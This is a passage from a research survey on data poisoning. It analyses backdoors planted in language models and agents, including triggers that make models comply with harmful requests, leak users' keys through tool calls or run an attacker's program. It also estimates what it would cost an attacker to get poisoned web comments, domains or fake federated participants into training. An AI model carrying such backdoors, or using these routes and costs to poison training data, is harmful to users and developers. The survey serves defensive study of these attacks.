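| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

*Poisoned documents had 1,680 tokens on average.*

The models also acquired the backdoor at similar points in training. Halfway through, for example, each model had trained on about half of its poisoned documents, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

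Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which might have offset the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the usual data test this by changing the amount of clean text without changing the model. Their results were similar, but they cover only a fourfold range of data and the two smaller model sizes. For the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents were enough, but the experiment can't show how much of that is due to model size.

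### Poison early, late or all at once

A second set of experiments used Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model with published copies saved at many points in its training. Souly and colleagues resumed training from these copies and planted a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, even though reaching the same number took about 50 times as much text at 0.1% as at 5%.

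The amount of clean training before the attack made little difference. The researchers took copies of the model that had trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches and trained each one on fully poisoned batches. Four of these batches, or about 4,100 poisoned examples, were enough for all three copies to learn the backdoor well.

That is far more than 250, partly because the backdoor was different and partly because models needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained a higher share of them. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and a batch produces one update however much poison it contains. This effect offers defenders little protection, since an attacker's web pages would normally be scattered through the corpus.

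Clean training after the attack matters more. The German backdoor slowly weakened when pretraining continued on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The speed depended on how the poison had been arranged, but three arrangements were too few to reveal a pattern. In fine-tuning, a long enough run of clean examples after the poison brought the attack success rate close to zero.

Poisoned examples placed at the very end of fine-tuning worked well if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant. They worked much less well if the learning rate fell toward zero, as it does in many training runs, because the last examples then hardly change the model. The same number of poisoned examples can therefore be enough or too few, depending on when they appear in training.

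### A hundred times as much fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, so that it would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. The researchers fitted a formula to the results, where n is the number of examples and k the number of poisoned ones:

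attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. The required k depends so weakly on n because it grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so this one is not reliable for much larger datasets.

Most of the clean examples in this experiment were harmless instructions. The clean examples closest to the attack were harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal. Every run had as many of these as poisoned examples, so half of the examples with harmful requests were always poisoned. The experiment shows that extra harmless instructions don't weaken the backdoor, but it doesn't show whether extra refusals would.

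Another experiment comes closer to testing that. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to answer in German when a trigger followed the question. The clean examples were ordinary questions with English answers, so adding more of them added examples of the behavior that the backdoor replaces. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the backdoor's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

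The learning rate had a much larger effect. In the dataset of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers raised the learning rate 16-fold. "Near-constant" in the paper's title therefore means that the number hardly changes with the amount of clean data, though it can still vary with the model, the planted behavior and the training settings.

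The paper leaves open whether more complex behavior requires more poisoned data, and whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training. In a simplified test, fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero.

### A higher threshold for tool calls

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks by sending commands, known as tool calls, to other software. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who fine-tunes an agent and publishes it for others to download. Once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year, the agent added a tool call that sent the user's passwords or keys to the attacker.

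In 161 training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model, the researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. It never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even with so little clean data that 750 would have been 49% of the total. With about 1,000 or more, it installed in many runs. When they grouped the runs by poisoned fraction instead, they found no steady trend.

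Near the threshold, the attack's success depended heavily on the random seed. Four runs with the same data and different seeds ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

The fraction of poisoned examples affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden until the trigger appeared.

| Poisoned examples compared with clean ones | Models with the backdoor installed | Of these, how many issued the malicious command on at most 2% of ordinary requests |
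|---|---|---|
| No more than the clean examples | 36 | 31 |
| More than the clean examples | 27 | 7 |

When too much of the data was poisoned, many models still learned the malicious command but also produced it without the trigger, which makes the attack easy to notice. The attacker therefore needs a minimum number of poisoned examples for the backdoor to work, but must keep them below a maximum fraction of the data for it to stay hidden.

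These runs provide little evidence about small fractions. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, and 750 poisoned examples were 19% of even the largest combination. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a bigger clean dataset doesn't protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples. Their results support this for a few thousand clean examples, but can't show whether 1,000 poisoned examples would still be enough among a million clean ones.

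### When a backdoor has to survive post-training

The gibberish backdoor only had to be present at the end of pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned each model into an agent through three stages of clean post-training. The attack succeeded if the finished agent issued a command to download and run the attacker's program.

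In the main experiment, each model trained on 100 billion tokens, and about 500,000 short poisoned documents made up 0.1% of them. One trigger was a company's name in a file path, which could appear in a user's request without the attacker doing anything. The other was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted the prompts for which at least one run issued the command.

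| Parameters | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

*Share of prompts with at least one success in 32 tries, averaged over three training runs.*

The largest model's success rate was 50.9% per try with the file path and 1.8% with the rare string. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance per try, at least one of 32 tries would succeed on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the attack worked repeatedly on a few prompts and never on most of them.

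Every model in this table had the same number and the same fraction of poisoned documents, so neither can explain the sevenfold difference in success rate between the smallest and largest models with the file-path trigger. The style of the poisoned documents also matters. With a different style, the largest model's success rate for the same trigger was 3.2% instead of 92.7%.

The difference between the triggers is harder to interpret because they were tested on different kinds of prompts. Prompts with the file path were requests to set something up, for which downloading and running a program is a natural step. For the rare string, the researchers had removed requests to download or install anything. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the tasks instead of the trigger.

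Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison for the largest model and the rare string, with one training run at each level.

| Poisoned documents | Share of 100 billion tokens | Success in 32 tries | Success per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The 20.0% comes from the most successful of three runs, which averaged 10.5% and went as low as 3.8%, so chance alone can easily explain why 2,500 documents did slightly better than 50,000. The backdoor survived at 2,500 documents, since the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, but it had become very weak. The gibberish backdoor worked reliably with 250 documents.

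Because the corpus had a fixed size, this decline could be due to the smaller number of poisoned documents or the smaller fraction. A few additional runs used a Chinchilla-optimal corpus for each model, so the same number of poisoned documents made up different fractions. The table combines these runs with the results above for the rare string.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
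|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | No run |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | No run | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

The three results in the last row don't settle whether the fraction or the absolute number matters, because each comes from a single run and results differ greatly between seeds. Success neither falls from left to right as the poisoned share drops from 0.07% to 0.01%, as it would if only the fraction mattered, nor stays about the same, as it would if only the number mattered.

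The first row is clearer. With 250 documents the attack never succeeded, and it also failed at all three sizes with the file-path trigger. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested was simpler and did not have to survive post-training, so the results don't contradict each other. But the figure of 250 applies to one kind of backdoor, and a developer can't use it as a general estimate of how many documents an attacker needs. An agent backdoor may need a larger but still constant number, or one that grows with the corpus.

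### Why a rare trigger may need only a number

One possible explanation for the near-constant number of poisoned documents is that clean data weakens a backdoor only if it contradicts the backdoor. A billion documents without the trigger would not train the model to respond to the trigger any differently.

A very simple model makes this precise. Let w be the strength of the link between a trigger and the planted behavior, from 0 for no link to 1 for a complete one. Each of k poisoned examples pulls w toward 1, and each of c clean examples that contain the trigger pulls it toward 0. Training may also include regularization, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, which pulls w toward 0 as strongly as R clean examples would. Training then minimizes

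k(1 − w)² + (c + R)w²,

which gives w = k/(k + c + R). For the link to reach half strength, the attacker needs k = c + R poisoned examples.

If the trigger never appears in clean data, c is zero and the attacker needs R poisoned documents, however large the corpus is. If the trigger appears in a fixed share of clean documents, c grows with the corpus, and so does the number of poisoned documents the attacker needs. The table shows this number for R = 200.

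| Clean documents | Trigger never appears | Trigger in one document per million | Trigger in one document per hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 200 | 201 | 10,200 |
| 100 million | 200 | 300 | about 1 million |
| 10 billion | 200 | 10,200 | about 100 million |

The last column resembles an attack on ordinary behavior, such as how a model writes about a common topic. The attacker has to match the honest documents on that topic, so the required fraction stays at about 1% however large the corpus is. The middle column shows that a number can look constant in small experiments but later grow in proportion to the corpus. Experiments with up to 260 billion tokens can't rule out such growth for corpora many times larger.

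Several results fit this explanation, though it is only an inference, because a language model is far more complicated than a single link. In the experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo, the extra clean examples never contained the trigger, and using a hundred times as many barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The clean examples in the tool-call experiments didn't contain the trigger either, and they kept the backdoor from spreading to ordinary requests without preventing the model from learning it.

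In the racing-game experiment by Kalra and colleagues, planting the backdoor also took far less poison than making ordinary driving worse. The size of the dataset never changed, so the experiment can't show how either requirement would grow with it.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, provide some theoretical support. They study attacks on linear classifiers in which a trigger shifts the input in some direction. For one common error measure, they prove that the attack is strongest in the direction in which clean data varies least, because clean data constrains the classifier little in that direction. They saw the same pattern in a neural network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned.

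However, their formulas depend on the fraction of poisoned data even for a trigger that clean data hardly contradicts. This is because Flynn and colleagues fix the strength of regularization relative to the average error per example. In the simple model above, doubling the dataset then doubles R, so the attacker needs twice as many poisoned examples and the fraction stays the same. If regularization is instead fixed relative to the total error, R stays the same, and so does the number of poisoned examples needed.

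Whether an attacker must poison a fixed number or a fixed fraction of the training examples to plant a rare trigger can therefore depend on how the training method behaves as the data grows. The pretraining results suggest that the counterpart of R in language models grows slowly, if at all. The theory doesn't predict this, since it doesn't cover language models or a fixed number of poisoned examples.

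The file-path trigger is at most weak evidence against the explanation. It gave much higher success rates than the rare string, even though file paths with the company's name can appear in ordinary text and the rare string does not. But the two triggers were tested on different tasks, and ordinary text that mentions such a path seldom shows how an agent should act on it. Clean data may therefore contradict the file-path trigger almost as rarely as it contradicts the rare string.

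The other half of the explanation, that attacks on ordinary behavior require a fixed fraction of the data, has less support from language models. The Souly, Pallakonda and Hu studies all used backdoors, so their results don't test this claim directly. The claim rests mainly on the argument that the attacker has to match the honest examples, which Kearns and Li turned into a theorem for classifiers.

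### What a percentage means for a defense

A defense proven to tolerate a fixed fraction of poisoned documents tolerates a larger number of them as the corpus grows. If a defense stopped every attack using up to 0.1% of the documents, it would stop 1,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of a million and a million in a corpus of a billion, so an attacker with 250 documents would threaten neither. The Lethal Dose Conjecture, which concerns the best possible defense, also allows the tolerable number to grow with the dataset. The experiments with 250 documents show only that this number doesn't grow in the same way under ordinary training without any defense.

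Percentages mislead when they are used to describe the attacker without a proof to support them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% of the training data is about 600 times as much poison as the gibberish backdoor needed, so a developer would underestimate the risk by assuming it is small because nobody could control 0.1% of a web-scale corpus. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as training data grows, because a larger corpus gives the attacker more places to insert documents while the number of documents needed stays about the same.

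A defense that looks for groups of unusual examples may do well in a test where 5% of the data is poisoned, because the poison then forms a large group. That result is weak evidence that the defense would work on a corpus with one poisoned document per billion tokens, the ratio for the largest model. A useful test would therefore keep the number of poisoned documents near the minimum the attack needs and increase the amount of clean data.

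A defense's tolerance can also be expressed as a number, as it is in certificates, but 250 documents is a hard number to reach with current methods. To certify a prediction against 250 inserted documents, Deep Partition Aggregation needs a lead of at least 500 votes and therefore at least 500 models. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 500 models leaves 520 million tokens for each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the one the developer wanted to train.

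### A filter that removes 99% of the poison

Developers usually filter web text before training on it. A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents it removes. Suppose a filter has a recall of 99% and an attacker wrote 0.1% of the tokens that reach it. The filter cuts the attacker's share to about 0.001% for any model, but the number of poisoned documents left is higher for models trained on more data.

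| Parameters | Poisoned documents before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 7,100 | 71 |
| 2 billion | 24,000 | 240 |
| 7 billion | 83,000 | 830 |
| 13 billion | 155,000 | 1,550 |

In the gibberish-backdoor experiments, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250. The filter would therefore protect the smallest model but leave the largest with six times as many poisoned documents as the attack needs. To get the largest model down to 100 poisoned documents, the filter would need recall above 99.9%. Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that filters need near-perfect recall.

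A filter increases the budget an attacker needs. If an attack needs k documents in the training set and the filter has recall r, the attacker has to submit about k/(1 − r) documents.

| Recall | Documents the attacker must submit to keep 250 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 250 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

These figures are averages, so with 25,000 submissions and a recall of 99%, the attacker has only about an even chance of getting 250 documents through. Submitting 28,000 raises the chance to about 97%.

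A filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents forces the attacker to submit 100 times as many, whether the attack requires a fixed number of them or a small fraction of the corpus. If it requires a fixed fraction, the attacker has to submit more documents as the corpus grows, so the filter's protection becomes stronger. If it requires a fixed number, such as 250, then 25,000 submissions are enough for a corpus of any size, and only better recall or a limit on what the attacker can submit will help.

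False alarms are less of a problem, because the developer can discard everything the filter flags without checking which documents are poisoned. Suppose a corpus has 260 million clean documents and 250 poisoned ones, and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the clean documents. It flags 2.6 million clean documents and about 248 poisoned ones. A reviewer would have to read more than 10,000 flagged documents, on average, to find each poisoned one, but discarding them all removes only 1% of the clean text.

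The calculation assumes that the filter catches each poisoned document independently with the same probability. An attacker's documents may be similar to one another, so a filter could catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A developer who measures 99% recall on known attacks can't assume the same recall for a new one. The more effective documents in the agent experiments read like ordinary prose, and Hu and colleagues expect filters that look for suspicious patterns to find few in them.

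Many developers of open models publish their filters, so an attacker can test each document in advance and submit only those that pass. The filter's recall against this attacker is close to zero, so the attacker again needs to submit only about 250 documents.

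## Where a realistic bound comes from

A developer cannot tell from a training set how much of it an attacker controls, so assuming a limit requires evidence from outside the data. The relevant evidence is who can contribute, what each contribution costs an attacker, and how many contributions reach the model. It may support a limit well below 1% for a keyboard app with a billion users, but it may not support any limit for a service that anyone can join for free.

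### When identities are free

John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* explains that if joining a system takes no money or effort, an attacker can keep registering identities until they have whatever share they want. The operator therefore can't assume any particular limit on that share.

Douceur also asked whether participants could defend themselves without a central authority by making each newcomer prove that it has some resource, such as computing power. The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with 500 times that participant's resources can pass as 500 participants. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse one computer to create an unlimited number of identities. Douceur concluded that a trusted authority has to vouch for identities, except under assumptions that are unrealistic for large systems.

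In federated learning, the server can act as this authority. It can require a verified phone number, a signed contract, or attestation, in which the phone's software platform confirms that a genuine device is running an unmodified app. These checks don't prove that a participant is honest, since an attacker can still buy real phones or feed false data to an unmodified app. But each identity now takes money or effort to get, so the operator can start to estimate how many an attacker could obtain.

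### What a percentage means for a billion phones

Shejwalkar and colleagues object that research on federated learning has ignored this cost. The attack papers they reviewed assumed that up to 25% of participants were malicious, and the defense papers assumed up to 50%. For an app with a billion installations, 25% means 250 million phones. The researchers estimate that a cheap phone costs about $25, so buying that many would cost over $6 billion. An attacker could instead rent hijacked phones or hide malicious code in a popular app, but would have to evade antivirus software and keep up with changes to the target app.

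They also argue that anyone with so many phones would have better uses for them, such as stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. This is reasonable for criminals who want money, but it has little bearing on a government or competitor that wants to damage one particular model. An insider at the app's developer might reach a double-digit percentage more easily, but could probably control the server too, and then no aggregation rule would help.

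Shejwalkar and colleagues propose much lower limits for products with many users: 0.1% of participants if the attacker can only poison data, and 0.01% if it can break into devices and alter their updates. These limits are judgments based on surveys and discussions with experts, not measurements of real attacks. The limits also assume that the operator has already dealt with fake accounts.

At these shares, attackers did limited damage to overall accuracy in the paper's tests. When 0.01% of participants sent arbitrary updates to a server that used the plain average, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on a set of shopping records. For handwritten characters, the paper reports a drop of ten percentage points in one place and about two in another. Robust rules did better, with the trimmed mean and a variant of Krum losing no accuracy and norm bounding losing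 less than five points when 0.1% of participants altered their updates for 5,000 rounds.

The results for the plain average depend on how the researchers measured accuracy. They recorded the best accuracy the model reached in any round, although they say a single arbitrary update can ruin the model. With 50 participants per round and 0.01% of the population malicious, the server draws a malicious participant about once every 200 rounds, so the model can reach good accuracy before that happens. An operator who hasn't saved earlier versions to go back to may be left with a ruined model.

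The proposed limits also make more sense for large populations than for small ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues apply them to any population of at least a thousand participants, but 0.1% is a million phones in a population of a billion and only one participant in a population of a thousand. In a group of 20 banks, a single malicious bank is 5%. For such groups, they argue that contracts and professional security teams make an attack through altered updates unlikely, but this doesn't limit the attacker's share if an attack happens.

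### The price of a participant

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) reaches a much less reassuring conclusion than the previous paper, although the two share an author. It distinguishes compromising existing participants, which gives the attacker access to their data, from adding fake ones, which have no real data.

Their price example uses cheap connected devices such as traffic cameras and routers, many of which criminals have already hijacked. The researchers assume that control of one hijacked device costs $1 and that only one device in 100 runs the target application. Any hijacked device can act as a fake participant, so a fake participant costs $1. A compromised participant must be a device that already runs the application, so the attacker has to buy control of 100 devices on average to get one, which costs $100.

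The table applies these prices to a system with 3,400 honest participants before the attack. Fake participants add to that total, while compromised ones are already counted in it.

| Malicious share | Fake participants | Cost | Compromised participants | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 179 | $179 | 170 | $17,000 |
| 10% | 378 | $378 | 340 | $34,000 |
| 20% | 850 | $850 | 680 | $68,000 |
| 30% | 1,458 | $1,458 | 1,020 | $102,000 |

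Both prices are assumptions, and the true ones could be very different. If each fake participant required a $25 phone, a 10% share would cost $9,450 instead of $378. But one computer can emulate many phones, so without attestation a fake participant could cost less than $1.

Fake participants might be cheap but useless, since they have no access to honest participants' data. Mozaffari and colleagues tested this by training an image classifier on CIFAR10 with 1,000 original participants, 25 of whom took part in each round. They also tested a mixed attack, in which the attacker compromised one real participant and used its data to make the fake ones more effective. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from each attack when 10% of participants were malicious.

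| Aggregation rule | Only fakes ($112) | One compromised, the rest fake ($111) | All compromised ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 27.0 | 42.5 | 43.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 39.8 | 54.2 | 55.8 |
| MultiKrum | 1.3 | 35.2 | 49.3 |
| Norm bounding | 26.3 | 29.4 | 37.1 |

*The researchers count the compromised participant in the mixed attack as part of the $111, because the attacker needs about that many hijacked devices anyway.*

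MultiKrum almost completely stopped an attacker with only fake participants, but one real participant's data was enough to get past it. For every aggregation rule, the mixed attack did at least 70% as much harm as the attack with only compromised participants, at about 1% of the cost. So even if an operator shows that compromising 100 participants is too expensive, the attacker's share could still be 10% or more.

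The damage also depends on the task. On handwritten characters with median aggregation, 10% fake participants reduce accuracy by only 2.5 points, and 10% compromised participants reduce it by 6.0.

The two papers differ mainly in the systems they consider. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that attackers can't add large numbers of fake participants to products such as Gboard and Siri, but they expect this to be a problem in applications with weaker controls. An operator can estimate a bound for its own system from how much an attacker would spend, what a participant costs, and how many honest participants there are. For example, an attacker with $10,000 could reach the following shares at the prices above.

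| Honest participants before the attack | Fakes at $1 | Phones at $25 | Compromised participants at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 3.8% | 1% |
| 1 million | 1% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 1 billion | 0.001% | 0.00004% | 0.00001% |

The same $10,000 buys anything from half of the participants to a negligible share. These prices are also unlikely to stay constant for large purchases, because millions of hijacked devices may not be for sale. An operator who is unsure could assume a higher share of malicious participants, but that reduces accuracy when honest participants hold very different data.

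### What current federated learning software assumes

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen et al., March 2026) compares research with the software that companies and universities offer. All 14 platforms it surveys support plain averaging, but only three list a defense such as Krum or Bulyan. An operator using one of the other 11 has no guaranteed tolerance for malicious updates and relies entirely on keeping attackers out.

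Chen and colleagues consider 1% to 10% malicious participants realistic, which is 10 to 1,000 times the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose. Neither range comes from observed attacks. Experiment size may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 participants, so 1% was the smallest share they could test.

In each round of the simulation, the server drew ten participants at random and averaged their updates without any special defense. Participants had different data, computing power and connections. The researchers compared six backdoor attacks under these conditions and under idealized ones.

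Under idealized conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. Under more realistic conditions, results varied widely. On hospital records, one attack still worked well, but three others were much less successful. Several attacks still had high success rates on photographs, film reviews and news articles. Raising the malicious share did not always help the attacker. On shopping records, one attack succeeded at one malicious share only by also ruining the model's ordinary accuracy.

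Drawing participants at random explains part of the change, because an attacker can no longer count on taking part in every round. Chen and colleagues calculate that a given participant has a 0.001% chance of being drawn five rounds in a row. But the attacker doesn't need the same participant each time. With ten malicious participants among the 100, the chance that at least one takes part is 67% per round and 13% for five rounds in a row.

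The simulation matters for realistic bounds because it tested backdoors, while the reassuring results of Shejwalkar and colleagues concern attacks on overall accuracy. If an operator can justify a limit of 1%, several simple rules may be enough to protect accuracy, but that limit does not rule out a backdoor.

### Buying domains and editing Wikipedia

For web data, the attacker pays for pages instead of participants. Carlini and colleagues estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M would have cost $60, which is about 0.15 cents for each of about 40,000 images. That fraction is ten times the 0.001% they cite as enough for a targeted error or a backdoor. The price was so low because a single expired domain can host many of the dataset's images, and whoever buys the domain controls all of them.

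The $60 was the price of particular domains at a particular time. The attack would fail against a dataset that includes the image files themselves. The publisher of a list can also add a hash of each image, a short code computed from the file, so that anyone who downloads the images can discard those that no longer match. This removes some harmless images too, since websites often resize or recompress their pictures.

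Wikipedia edits are free, but volunteers revert vandalism quickly, so the attacker has to predict when a snapshot will copy a given article and edit it just beforehand. Wikipedia could make this harder by copying articles in an unpredictable order, or by delaying each snapshot so that volunteers have time to revert bad edits.

Since that work, Wikipedia has become a tiny part of some large training sets. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, it provides 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset for pretraining language models, so an attacker who rewrote every Wikipedia article would control less than 0.1% of the dataset. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of the documents in two other well-known datasets.

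Experiments have shown that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor at several model sizes. English Wikipedia has about seven million articles, so 250 is about 0.004% of that number and a far smaller share of a full training set. The developer therefore has to ask whether an attacker can get a few hundred documents into the training set.

### From a web comment to the training set

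*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July 2026, estimates such a bound for comments on other people's websites. The researchers replaced existing comments with their own text in pages from a December 2025 crawl, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the pages through the public software that prepares data for Dolma 3.

| Stage | Share that passes |
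|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment remains when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filters for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives 0.134%, so an attacker who picks pages at random from the crawl has to try about 190,000 of them to get 250 comments into the training set. The researchers consider this feasible with automated commenting.

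The figure of 190,000 could be too high or too low, depending on the attacker and the websites. Most of the attempts fail because the page has no comments, so an attacker who skips those pages needs only about 6,300 posted comments. The attacker could also use the public filters to find pages that are likely to pass. Rewriting the comments with feedback from the filters did not noticeably improve their survival, probably because the filters evaluate the whole page and a comment is only a small part of it.

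Several other factors make the attack harder. The 3.4% counts pages that show comments, but only about 23% of them let visitors post without an account. If the attacker can use only these, the number of random pages rises to about 820,000. The simulation also leaves out spam filters and human moderators. If they remove nine comments in ten, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts. And because every page in the sample came from an existing crawl, the estimate assumes that a crawler will revisit the page after the attacker posts.

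The comments were also much shorter, averaging 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens per document in the experiments with 250 poisoned documents. If the amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the training set and over six million attempts.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in a cleaner style before training. In a test of this step, random gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. With rewriting, an attacker would need over 15 million attempts to get 250 gibberish documents into the training data, but just under 300,000 to get in 250 documents with such a claim. A developer may therefore need a different bound for each kind of attack, even when the attacker uses the same websites.

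The researchers also point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3, but the two percentages have different denominators. The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, and an attacker would reach it only by trying every page in the crawl. Because filters also remove many ordinary pages, the poisoned share of the finished dataset would be higher. If ordinary pages passed the filters at the same 5.5% rate, poisoned pages would make up about 2.4% of the documents, though a much smaller share of the tokens.

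The same method can show that attackers can't use a particular route. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl does not do. Developers could close the comment route by removing comments before training. WordPress, which runs on 85% of the pages with comments, could also make anonymous posting harder on many sites at once.

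### How much of the poison remains after tuning

Getting text into the training set does not guarantee a lasting effect. The researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that contained short texts favoring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then fine-tuned each model on clean examples of safe and helpful conversation. The table shows how much more often the poisoned models preferred the favored company than clean models of the same size did, in percentage points averaged over three pairs of companies.

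| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens, before tuning | 0.001%, after | 0.1% of tokens, before tuning | 0.1%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

With 0.1% poisoned tokens, the smallest model kept about 40% of the added preference after tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The researchers tested only 20 questions for each pair of companies, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. The overall decline with model size is clearer than any single result. It is unknown whether the decline continues in models hundreds of times larger.

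The results before tuning are relevant to whether a budget should be stated as a fraction or a number. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at 0.001% the smallest saw about 26,000 poisoned tokens and the largest about 520,000. The added preference rose from 3.0 to 11.2 points although the fraction stayed the same. Either the larger number of poisoned tokens or the larger model could explain this, because both grew together. At 0.1% the effect was about 20 points at every model size, which suggests that more poison would have added little.

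These results mean an attacker who wants a lasting preference in a finished model may need more poisoned data than the inclusion estimate suggests. They don't show the same for backdoors with rare triggers, which clean tuning examples may contradict less often.

### Limiting time instead of quantity

If posting another comment or registering another account takes almost no money or effort, the developer may have no good reason to assume a limit on how many an attacker can create. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), Wang and Feizi propose limiting the attacker's time instead. In their model, each training example is labeled with the date it became available, and the attacker may add or remove any number of examples during the attack.

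*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* defines two budgets. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last. If an attack runs from the start of January to the end of March and data collection continues to the end of December, its earliness is 12 months and its duration is three months.

Their defense, temporal aggregation, takes a vote as Deep Partition Aggregation does, but splits the data by date. Suppose an email company trains one model on each month's data and lets the latest 24 models vote on whether a message is spam. Twenty vote "spam" and four vote "legitimate". If an attack began within the last seven months, it can have affected at most the last seven models. Even if it switched all seven from "spam" to "legitimate", "spam" would still win by 13 to 11. An eighth switch would produce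 a tie. The number of fake emails doesn't matter, because each model has only one vote.

An attack that lasts at most seven months also affects at most seven of these models, whenever it takes place. If each model trains on several months of data, the attack must be shorter to stay within seven models. With three months per model, a five-month attack can affect seven models, because poisoned data remains in the training sets of the next two models after the attack ends. In general, an attack that lasts τ periods can affect τ + n − 1 models if each model trains on n periods.

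This approach needs dates that the attacker can't falsify. A company can record when its own users created their data. On the web, the owner of a domain can put any date on a page, so a developer would have to use the date the page was first crawled. That date doesn't work for comments, because someone can add a new comment to a page that was first crawled ten years ago. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests comparing copies of the same page from different crawls, which would show when a comment appeared.

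Wang and Feizi assume that the attacker has some influence over dates. The attacker can choose when to post, and can block an honest example and submit it again later. But it can't backdate a post, so to poison more periods it has to start earlier or continue for longer.

A developer also needs a reason to believe that the attack was recent or short, and sometimes has one. An attack that uses a new product's name can hardly have begun before anyone knew that name. Operators may notice a flood of fake accounts within days because of its size, and vandalism on Wikipedia rarely lasts long. In federated learning, a server could ignore new accounts for their first few months to leave time to find large groups of fakes, but this would not stop an attacker who takes over phones with old accounts.

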